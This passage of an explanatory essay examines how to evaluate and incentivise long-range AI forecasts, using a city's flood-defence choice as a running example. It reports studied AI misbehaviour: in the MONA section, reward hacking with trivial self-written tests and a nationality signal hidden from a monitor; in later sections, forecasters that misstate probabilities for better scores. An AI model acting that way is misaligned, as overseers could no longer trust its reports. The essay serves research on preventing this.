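The comparison has weaknesses. Both of the more accurate models used three frames of history and the least accurate used only one, which might explain the difference. Each version also came from a single training run. That matters because Singh reports that another large effect in the same project, which had looked extremely unlikely to be chance, disappeared when a different version of the model was used. The result is best read as a counterexample showing that a developer who picks the world model with the best short-range score can end up with worse long-range plans. It doesn't show how often this happens.

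An accurate world model also helps a planner only if the planner uses it well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let AI agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Most of the agents did worse on average with this simulator than without it. They rarely used it, and when they did, they often misread the results or failed to act on them sensibly. Models in the GPT-5 family were the exception, and today's best models are considerably stronger, so the problem may be temporary.

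These experiments involve toy worlds, and a language model that advises a city doesn't have to simulate eighty years one step at a time. It could estimate directly how often cities with similar defences have flooded, much as a forecaster uses historical averages for weather more than ten days ahead. This keeps small errors from compounding, but the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the future resembles the past. We may eventually learn from ForecastBench's ten-year questions how well language models make such estimates, but the first answers will arrive in the mid-2030s and cover only an eighth of the city's horizon.

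## Ways to judge a long-range forecast before its date, or to do without one

The council has to choose a flood defence before anyone can score a ten-year forecast from today's AI systems, let alone an eighty-year one. Researchers have looked for earlier evidence about distant forecasts, and for ways of planning, and of training AI systems, that require less foresight.

### Predicting the next forecast

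A system may be able to forecast well at long range even though its training gives it no incentive to do so. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to deal with this. Arun imagines a model called Requiem that forecasts events a month ahead better than the best human superforecasters. In August 2032 someone asks it about November's presidential election, and it gives a polished forecast that turns out to be poor, even on intermediate points that it should have got right. This happens because developers always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered, so they could use real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. They graded longer forecasts on how good the answers looked, and Requiem learned to make them look good.

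Arun's remedy is to break the three months into shorter steps. On 7 August the developers ask the model what it will forecast on 7 September. When September comes, they score the August answer against the new forecast and ask what the model will say in October. Only the October forecast has to wait for the election. Suppose the model gives a candidate the chances below, and the candidate wins:

| Date of forecast | Stated chance of winning | Scored against | Penalty (squared gap) |
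|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 60% | September's forecast, 70% | 0.01 |
| 7 September | 70% | October's forecast, 55% | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | 55% | The result, 100% | 0.2025 |

To see why this rewards honesty, start at the end. The October forecast faces the real result, so the model does best by stating its real probability. In September it does best by stating the average of the forecasts it might make in October. If it thinks the October polls are equally likely to leave it at 80% or 60%, that average is 70%, which is also its real probability in September. The same reasoning carries back to August. Writing *f*ₜ for the forecast at step *t*, and E for the model's expectation at that step,

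$$f_t = E_t[f_{t+1}] = E_t[\text{outcome}]$$

The method closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard way of training systems that act over many steps. Such a system keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how well things will go from its current state *s*. When it reaches the next state, *s*′, it moves the old estimate towards the new one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

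Here *r* is any reward received along the way, *γ* sets how much later rewards count, and *α* sets the size of the correction. In the election example, *s* is August, *s*′ is September, *r* is 0 and *γ* is 1. If *α* is 0.1, the August estimate moves from 60% to 61%. Temporal-difference learning makes a system better at predicting, whereas Arun mainly wants to give a system that can already predict well a reason to do so. Arun hopes that explaining the scheme to the model would work fairly well even before any training.

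The developers must still control the rewards when the final outcome arrives, and must be able to measure that outcome properly. If they score the last forecast against a measurement that someone has tampered with, every earlier forecast becomes a prediction of that measurement instead of the real outcome. The model also has to believe that the developers will carry out the scoring, and its forecasts must not influence the outcome, as a published election forecast might. Arun warns against training a second system to score well on the forecasts, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements. The scheme works only on a model that cares about its score in the near future, so it would not stop a model that simply wants to please its reader from doing so.

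Small biases can also build up. Suppose the model has a preference for stating optimistic forecasts and expects its later selves to have the same preference. Under the Brier score, each step then adds a fixed amount to the forecast. If that amount is one percentage point, three monthly steps add three points, but eighty yearly steps add eighty, which would turn a real 15% into a stated 95%. Training should reduce the bias, since the bias causes an error at every step. But a one-point error is hard to detect when honest forecasts move by ten points a year. Detecting it reliably in the first step would take about 400 chains.

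Arun reports no experiments, and the eighty-year forecast fits the conditions poorly. An adviser that repeated "95%" every year would have a perfect score until the city flooded. It would have a reason to say anything else only if it believed someone would still be scoring it in eighty years. The method suits the two-year cost forecast much better, because the city could check the last of the 24 monthly steps against its accounts.

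### Checking forecasts against one another

Forecasts on related questions have to obey the laws of probability, and people can check this without waiting for any outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made at least one bad forecast, although the check doesn't show which.

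Similarly, the adviser can't give the city a better chance of staying dry for eighty years than for forty. The council could also ask it separately for three probabilities: that future councils maintain the gates, that the city stays dry for eighty years if they do, and that both happen. If the adviser's first two answers are 90% and 97%, the third must be 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87%. If it says 80% instead, at least one of the three answers is wrong.

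Even very capable systems make mistakes that such checks expose. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), these changes moved the program's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, a serious error that a beginner could recognise. Deliberately searching for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting the program examine eight times as many moves reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

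*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether consistency predicts accuracy by comparing language models' results on ten consistency checks with their Brier scores. The paper measures each violation by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, a trader can sell two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

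The table shows how strongly violations went with inaccuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's violations predicted its Brier score perfectly.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
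| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was the most informative and the closest to the city's question about maintenance. But part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both the checks and the forecasts. Errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, only slightly below the figures for the ten checks combined. The models also date from 2024, and they were far less consistent than a city would want. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite. A failure was an error at least as bad as giving the two probabilities that add up to 110%.

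Consistency becomes a weaker sign of accuracy when someone designs a forecaster to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues built one that asked a language model several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. It became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but not reliably more accurate. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of their ten checks perfectly.

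Perfectly consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. The forecaster that gave a machine a 99% chance of reaching step 1,000, when the real chance was 10%, worked out all its answers from a single formula, so they would pass every one of these checks. So would the city's two forecasts of 69% and 98%, which came from different priors over the ice-sheet models. The city should run consistency checks because they take little effort and can expose an adviser whose forecasts contradict each other, but they can't expose one whose forecasts follow consistently from a false picture of the coast. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which could test whether consistency still predicts accuracy several years ahead.

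### Predicting another group's forecast

A forecast can also be scored against the judgement of other good forecasters instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two groups that don't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Each forecaster expects the other group to look for the truth, so the best way to predict its median is usually to do the same.

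The researchers tested this on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast such things as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases for the end of the month. Some were told they would be scored against the outcomes, others that they would be scored against a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that accuracy didn't matter. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median score for single best guesses was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the rest, so predicting the panel was about as accurate as predicting the outcomes. When the researchers scored the full ranges that people gave, the outcome group did slightly better. This is evidence that the incentive makes people try, but the questions resolved in less than four weeks, so it doesn't show that the incentive works over decades.

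The method can also reward agreement on a poor answer. Imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize if they all agree. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer zero without any work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues show that one participant who always works hard can rule out the low-effort agreements, as long as the others know this person is taking part and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer.

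Hard work doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that each forecaster receives independent information that is right on average. If everyone's information is off by the same amount *b*, all the forecasts shift by *b*, and the gap between one forecast and the median stays the same. For example, if two panels both believe the ground sinks 2 millimetres a year when it really sinks 5, they will still predict each other's forecasts perfectly.

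Rewarding forecasters for matching another group could make them less accurate, as the 2022 forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad illustrate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave AI's gold-medal result an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both forecasts were far too low, but if the institute had rewarded each group for matching the other, the specialists would have had a reason to lower theirs further. Choosing the panel by past accuracy wouldn't necessarily help, because participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

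Using the method on AI systems would add another difficulty. If the city scored its adviser against a panel of engineers, the adviser would learn to report what engineers believe, as Christiano's human simulator does. Scoring it against other AI systems avoids this, but systems trained on the same documents may share the same wrong figure for subsidence. An adviser that discovered something nobody else knew would lose points for reporting it. Karger and colleagues deal with this among people by using large teams that share information, so that the other side has probably found the same facts. That works less well for an adviser that is useful because it knows more than anyone else.

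The method may still improve human judgement on questions that the city can't score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it only improved forecasts of events one to five years ahead.

### Testing on the past

People can also test long-range forecasts now by having a model forecast from a date long ago. For example, a developer can train a model only on text written before 1930 and ask it about 2010. Evans calls such systems *vintage* models in *Vintage Large Language Models*. They are meant to prevent leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats leakage as a central problem in testing AI forecasters on past events.

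*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a vintage model released in April 2026 and trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and patents. The researchers tested how well it predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for several vintage models tested on 2,344 events, whereas an ordinary modern model predicted the wording about equally well throughout.

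Surprise is a crude measure of foresight, because unfamiliar words can raise it as well as unexpected events. The levelling-off may mean only that knowledge of 1930 no longer helped much. Talkie's actual predictions are not encouraging. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 with steamships and railways.

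Even talkie has a little information from after its cutoff date, including about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some of its training documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by removing library stamps, editors' notes and web addresses from their texts. When they trained their model to answer questions, they accepted only answers made up of words from the historical source and a short list of common words.

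Researchers have measured the accuracy of models with more recent cutoffs, but mostly over short horizons:

- *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Their forecasts of share returns, based on 61,000 news headlines about companies, would have earned high returns for the risk involved.
- *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tested models that forecast from past figures instead of text. Across 13 international markets, one family's squared errors at twelve months were 11–13% lower than those from predicting the historical average. Replacing the models with versions trained on later data generally didn't help.
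- *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger modern models remember economic outcomes and recall them when given a date. The tests couldn't settle whether small dated models do so too.

Vintage models are also much weaker than the best current systems. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the accuracy of its own vintage models as a conservative lower limit on how accurate forecasts can be without leakage.

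None of these results measures the accuracy of forecasts several decades ahead, although Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts get worse as the time span grows. Someone could ask talkie for the probability that each of a thousand harbours would flood by 2010, then compare its answers with the records. That would be some of the first direct evidence about an AI's calibration over eighty years. But because the harbours all share one history, a single missed war or invention could make hundreds of the answers inaccurate. People who know what happened would also be choosing the questions, and might ask about things that nobody in 1930 would have thought to ask about.

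The test would also measure talkie rather than the city's adviser. Levine and colleagues estimate that the surviving text could support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A city can't build a 2026-level system with a 1930 knowledge cutoff, so it would have to guess how much better the newer system is at long-range forecasting.

### Deciding in stages

The council could instead choose a plan that depends less on the forecast. Suppose a high wall costs £100 million. A low wall costs £60 million if the city gives it foundations strong enough to carry more, and raising it later costs another £70 million. If *q* is the probability that the high-sea model of the ice sheet is right, building in stages has an expected cost of

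$$60 + 70q \text{ million pounds}$$

This is less than £100 million whenever *q* is below 57%. *q* was 50% under one prior over the ice-sheet models and about 0.1% under the other. Building in stages is cheaper under both, so the council doesn't have to settle which prior is right before it starts building. It can wait to decide whether to raise the wall until after 2035, when the two models begin to predict different measurements.

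The plan works only if the measurements give enough warning. If the sea starts to rise quickly and construction takes fifteen years, the city may learn which model was right too late to act. A future council also has to be willing to pay the £70 million.

Christiano and colleagues apply a similar idea to very powerful AI in an appendix on what they call *narrow elicitation*. People would ask the AI only a few limited questions, mainly whether they will be safe in the near future and still able to make the next decision for themselves. They would leave judgements about the distant future to their later selves, who will know more. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very general and powerful AI.

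This shortens the forecast a great deal. This year's council would need to know only that next year's will be safe, well informed and free to choose. It still needs an honest answer, so the problem of telling a direct translator from a human simulator remains. Judging whether next year's council will be free to choose can also require a longer forecast. If the city sells the land behind the low wall, next year's council will be safe but may have lost the only place where it could build a higher one. Somebody has to look more than a year ahead to see that this loss matters.

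### Approval in advance

An AI that takes many small steps could also follow a long-range strategy that nobody understands. This is a particular danger with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for the results of its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the reward for such strategies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

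$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the outcome. Training therefore gives the system no reason to take a step whose only benefit comes from a later trick, and any planning has to make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which a bad program could pass. A model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on tests it had never seen.

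In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality.

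The approval has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome a fixed copy of the model achieved from that point on, the hidden signals returned. So MONA shifts long-range forecasting from the AI to the people who approve its steps. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that these overseers could take their time and draw on prediction markets or whole research projects.

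MONA's drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that people can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. If the city's adviser has a correct belief about the coast that no engineer would accept, it won't be rewarded under MONA for acting on that belief.

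### When the city can choose only once

MONA might suit an AI that operates the gates, because engineers can judge whether closing them before tonight's surge is sensible. It offers little help in choosing the defence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop a system from getting a high reward for a single bad action, such as an answer that flatters the user. They advise developers to make each step as large as people can accurately evaluate, and choosing a barrier that has to last eighty years is a far larger step than that.

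Staging also fails if the ground can't support foundations for a higher wall. Suppose the city must choose now between a low wall for £60 million and a high wall for £100 million, and the low wall would lead to £1 billion of damage if the high-sea model is right. The low wall's expected cost is 60 + 1,000*q* million pounds, so the high wall is better if *q* is above 4%. If *q* is 50%, the low wall's expected cost is £560 million, and the adviser should recommend the high wall. If *q* is 0.1%, it is £61 million, and the adviser should recommend the low wall.

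The choice now depends entirely on the prior, which made no difference when the city could build in stages. The council could build the high wall whatever the adviser says, but if the low-sea model turns out to be right, it will have paid £40 million for height the city never needed.

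## How choosing a plan distorts the forecast about it

The adviser compares several thousand designs and gives the council its forecast for whichever came out best. This forecast can be misleading even if the adviser is accurate on ordinary questions, because picking the best forecast also tends to pick out errors in that design's favour. Nobody finds out whether the forecasts about the rejected designs were right. A published forecast may also change the outcome it describes.

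### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 1,000 flood designs would each give the city an 80% chance of staying dry. The adviser's forecasts typically miss by about 5 percentage points, as often too low as too high. The highest of the 1,000 forecasts will be about 96%. The adviser recommends that design and overstates the city's chance of staying dry by about 16 points, even though the forecasts are right on average across all the designs.

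Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave this effect its name. In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1. The option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The gap grows with the number of options:

| Options, all worth zero | Average estimate for the best-looking option |
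|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper after finding that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, people who follow the estimates choose the best option 73% of the time. They should still expect the option they choose to fall short of its estimate by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

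Suppose the true values of the thousand designs also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's forecast is then about 4.6 on average, and its true value about 2.3. That is still a very good design, since the average one is worth zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that the decision may be sensible even though the estimate of how well it will turn out is too optimistic. But even when the design is a good choice, a city council that believes the inflated forecast might cancel its evacuation plan or buy too little insurance.

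### Correcting the winner's forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose the designs' true values vary around an average *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and the errors have standard deviation *σ*. If both follow a bell curve, the corrected value of a design with estimate *V* is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

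When *m* is zero and both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is one half, so the winner's 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is right on average.

If the errors are equally large for every design, the correction lowers the winner's forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The correction can change the ranking when some estimates are much less certain than others. A reader of the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. All nine actually contain 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than they would have from the box labeled 50.

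The same thing could happen with flood defences. Suppose the adviser's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 900 conventional designs and 2 for 100 unusual ones. The true values again vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 5.6 among the unusual designs and 3.6 among the conventional ones, so without the correction the adviser will nearly always recommend an unusual design, the type it understands least. The correction reduces these estimates to about 1.1 for the unusual design and 2.9 for the conventional one.

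The correction depends on knowing how large the errors are. If the adviser thinks its errors are 0.5 when they are really 1, it will lower its estimate for the winning design from 4.6 only to 3.7, although the design is worth 2.3. The correction also needs a sensible prior, and there may be no obvious one for designs unlike anything a city has built.

If an adviser were well calibrated about these designs, the ones it valued at 4.6 would be worth 4.6 on average, so its estimates would already include the correction. But a good record on closing tests doesn't show that the adviser is calibrated about the best of several thousand unbuilt barriers.

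A second opinion can help. If the city's engineers independently estimate the winning design's value, their estimate will average 2.3, because their errors played no part in choosing it. The benefit disappears if they use the same wrong subsidence figure as the adviser. One reader of the essay also recommended examining the highest-ranked options most closely before making a final choice.

### Searching a world model for its flaws

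A planner can keep changing a plan in whatever way improves the predicted result, rather than only comparing a fixed list of designs. If the world model is too optimistic about some unusual sequence of actions, this search may lead the planner to choose it. For example, a harbour model might wrongly predict that opening two gates in quick alternation cancels out a surge. No data would have corrected this error, because nobody has ever operated the gates like that.

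Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Action Verifier* why this is hard to guard against. A robot's world model has to predict the effects of many actions, including bad ones, but recordings of robots contain few examples of most of these actions. Existing ways of estimating the model's errors work fairly well only where data are plentiful, so *σ* is hardest to estimate for the plans where it is probably largest.

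One method for training robots generates a plausible future scene, infers which actions would lead there, and uses the world model to predict what those actions would do. A large mismatch between the prediction and the generated scene suggests an error, so the robot tries the actions and the model learns from the result. Across nine simulated tasks, this roughly halved the data the world model needed and improved the robots' later performance by more than 22%.

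In *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a robot records each prediction from its world model that its planner relies on, checks it against what happened, and groups the results by operating conditions, location and horizon. If similar predictions have often failed, the robot takes another look or plans a shorter distance ahead. In a simulated object-handling task, this lowered the failure rate of the predictions the robot relied on by 4.8 percentage points, compared with rejecting the same number at random. The uncertainty range was wide, from 0.8 to 8.7 points.

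Neither experiment measured how strongly a planner selects for errors in its model. The closest evidence is Singh's finding that more accurate one-step models can lead to worse plans for distant goals. Selection for errors could explain that result, but Singh didn't test for it. The arithmetic of the optimizer's curse is certain, but the size of its effect on planners that search a learned model is still poorly measured.

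Searching for a plan can also go wrong when the model makes no errors. As in the diamond puzzle, the planner may pick a plan whose results only look good on camera, a danger Hubinger and colleagues also point out.

### Plans that nobody carries out

DreamLedger can check only the predictions that its robot acts on. The city's records will have the same gap, which will hide some of the adviser's errors more than others. If the adviser overrates a type of barrier, some city will probably build one and discover the mistake, but nobody will build a type it underrates, so that mistake will go unnoticed. Li, Tian and colleagues worked in simulation, so unlike a real city, they could test a random sample of the predictions their system had rejected. These failed more often than the ones it had accepted.

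The gap also creates an incentive to lie. Suppose a storm gate breaks in October. A new motor has a 50% chance of working by winter, and patching the old one has a 25% chance. The city will choose whichever repair gets the higher forecast, and the adviser cares only about getting a good Brier score. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the city buys the new motor and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If it gives the new motor only 20% and the patch an honest 25%, the city patches the old motor and the adviser's expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast, so over many such decisions the adviser would look perfectly calibrated.

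*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) takes these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. That paper proved that the problem can arise under any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. In the flood case the incentive may be harmless, because when every design has a better-than-even chance of keeping the city dry, the best design is also the easiest to predict. But an adviser scored on its cost forecasts could favour an expensive design with a predictable price over a cheaper one with an uncertain price.

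### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each option. The organiser picks the option with the best odds and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses a decision market to choose which of two developers to hire. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader honestly raises A's figure to 70%, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the trader is paid for having improved A's forecast.

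Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reward honesty about every option only if the organiser might choose any of them. They also showed how to set the payments. If the organiser chooses option *a* with probability *d*ₐ, and *s* is an ordinary proper score, the trader receives

$$\text{payment} = \frac{s(\text{forecast},\ \text{outcome})}{d_a}$$

Suppose the manager hires B with 99% probability and A with 1%. Scores on B are multiplied by about 1.01 and scores on A by 100. Since A is hired only 1% of the time, the two forecasts matter equally on average, and the trader gains nothing by changing the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked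 ones count for more.

The drawback is that the organiser must sometimes choose an option it believes is worse, possibly the worst of all. The rarer those choices are, the larger the payments become, with no upper limit. If the city considered 3,000 designs and gave each rejected one a one-in-a-million chance, it would build something other than its favourite only 0.3% of the time. But the score on a rejected design would be multiplied by a million, and an AI system in training would need about a million decisions to see any particular rejected design chosen once. Chen and colleagues admit that people wouldn't believe a manager who promised to hire the slower developer occasionally. People would be even less likely to believe a council that promised to build a bad sea wall if a lottery selected it.

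### Paying for a good recommendation

The city could instead always adopt the design the adviser recommends and ask the adviser to forecast only that design's results. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, found that payments can reward the adviser only for naming the best option and stating its expected value if honesty is to remain the adviser's best strategy. If the city also pays for accuracy about, say, the range of possible costs, the adviser again has a reason to recommend a predictable design.

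One rule that works depends on the value *v* that the adviser reports and the value *y* that the city eventually gets:

$$\text{payment} = v\,y - \frac{v^2}{2}$$

If the adviser recommends a design with an expected value of *μ* and reports a value of *v*, its expected payment is *vμ* − *v*²/2. This is highest when *v* equals *μ*, where it is *μ*²/2, so the adviser earns more by recommending a better design. Suppose the best design is worth £40 million on average. With values in millions, the adviser expects a payment of 800 if it recommends that design and reports 40. Reporting 50 instead lowers the expected payment to 750, and recommending a design worth £30 million lowers it to 450 at most. Oesterheld and Conitzer think of such rules as selling the adviser shares in the project at a rising price. The adviser buys shares until the next one costs more than it expects a share to pay.

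These payments give the adviser the kind of stake in the project's success that Bengio's design removes. They also require the city to put a number on everything it cares about. If that number leaves out the neighboring farms, the adviser profits from flooding them whenever that helps the city. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that the method can fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker values or reports. For an eighty-year project, most of the payment would arrive far too late.

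Boeken and colleagues show one way around the restrictions. If the city knows that any two options differ in value by more than some minimum, it can add a bonus for accurate forecasts. The bonus must be too small to make a worse option attractive.

Hudson's own proposal uses at least two forecasters. With two, each receives its accuracy score minus the other's. If one tricks the city into patching the old motor, prediction becomes easier for both, and the advantage cancels out. The city can then always choose the option it likes best, without choosing at random or putting a value on every outcome. In a small simulated environment, training on these scores made the forecasts more accurate and the decisions better. The training could also remove manipulative behavior that a model had already learned.

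Hudson's main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two AI systems with the same false belief about the coast would both score zero, and the competition would not reveal the error. The main scheme also does not reward them for accuracy about rejected options, although a forecaster that lies too much about one gives its rival a chance to outscore it.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes another approach, which avoids the missing comparison by scoring a recommendation against an outcome that people will observe whatever they decide. A city can measure the height of each storm surge no matter which wall it has built, and engineers can then work out which of the other walls would have held. This would give evidence about thousands of rejected designs at once. It wouldn't show whether councils would have maintained them, because councils might have made different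 decisions about a design that was cheaper to maintain.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The adviser's forecasts can also affect events without changing which design the city picks. Suppose the adviser publishes the chance that voters will approve a tax to maintain the gates. If it announces 5%, campaigners give up and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 50%, they work hard and the chance really is 50%. Both forecasts would be accurate. When a forecast *p* is correct, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*):

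| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

A forecaster that optimizes only its score will announce a 5% chance of success, whatever the city wants, because near-certain defeat is easier to predict than a close vote. In the worst case, this incentive could favor outcomes in which people die, since, as Hudson notes, a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

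In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues called this *performative prediction* and distinguished two kinds of forecast. A *performatively stable* forecast is still the best one after people have reacted to it, as both tax forecasts are. A *performatively optimal* forecast gets the best score when its own influence on the outcome is taken into account. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that under fairly mild conditions a forecast is almost never both, so a forecaster that seeks the best score will usually state something it doesn't believe.

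For example, suppose 30% is the only forecast that would be accurate once announced, and each point above or below it moves the real chance a fifth of a point in the same direction. Announcing 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.210, where lower is better. Announcing 23% lowers the real chance to about 29% and the score to 0.207. The second forecast is off by about six points but scores better because it makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

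A better scoring rule can fix only part of this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules for yes-or-no questions that discourage manipulation in a model of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, if a forecast's influence is limited, some rule will make yes-or-no forecasts arbitrarily close to honest. But such a rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest.

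Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which could keep cases low, while a forecast of few cases may lead it to do nothing, which could let cases rise. Boeken and colleagues solve this by asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct if the forecasts affect the number of cases only through the government's choice. A flood forecast might not meet this condition, since it could also influence insurers and house buyers. Splitting the forecast by action also brings back the incentive to lie about the action that nobody takes.

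Another solution, from Boeken and colleagues, is to stop penalising forecasters for uncertainty they can't remove. They estimate how much of the Brier score comes from the unpredictability of the outcome and subtract it, so the two accurate tax forecasts score equally. The estimate requires at least two outcomes for every action people take. A city can get these for gate closings, but not for an eighty-year project.

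### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong suggested a more direct way to remove the incentive, and developed it with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017. A *counterfactual oracle* is scored only when nobody reads its answer. For instance, a random device could hide 1% of the answers, which would be scored after people saw what happened. People would read the other 99%, but those would not be scored. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because the scored answers have no readers.

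Its answers therefore describe a world in which nobody has read them. That is fine for a forecast of next year's sea level, which the oracle's answer won't affect. It is less useful for the maintenance tax, since the city wants to know how the vote will go after people have seen the forecast. For flood designs, the oracle could earn a score only when the city built something without reading its advice about it. Hiding fewer answers makes those cases rarer but leaves fewer scores to learn from, which is a smaller version of the problem with decision markets.

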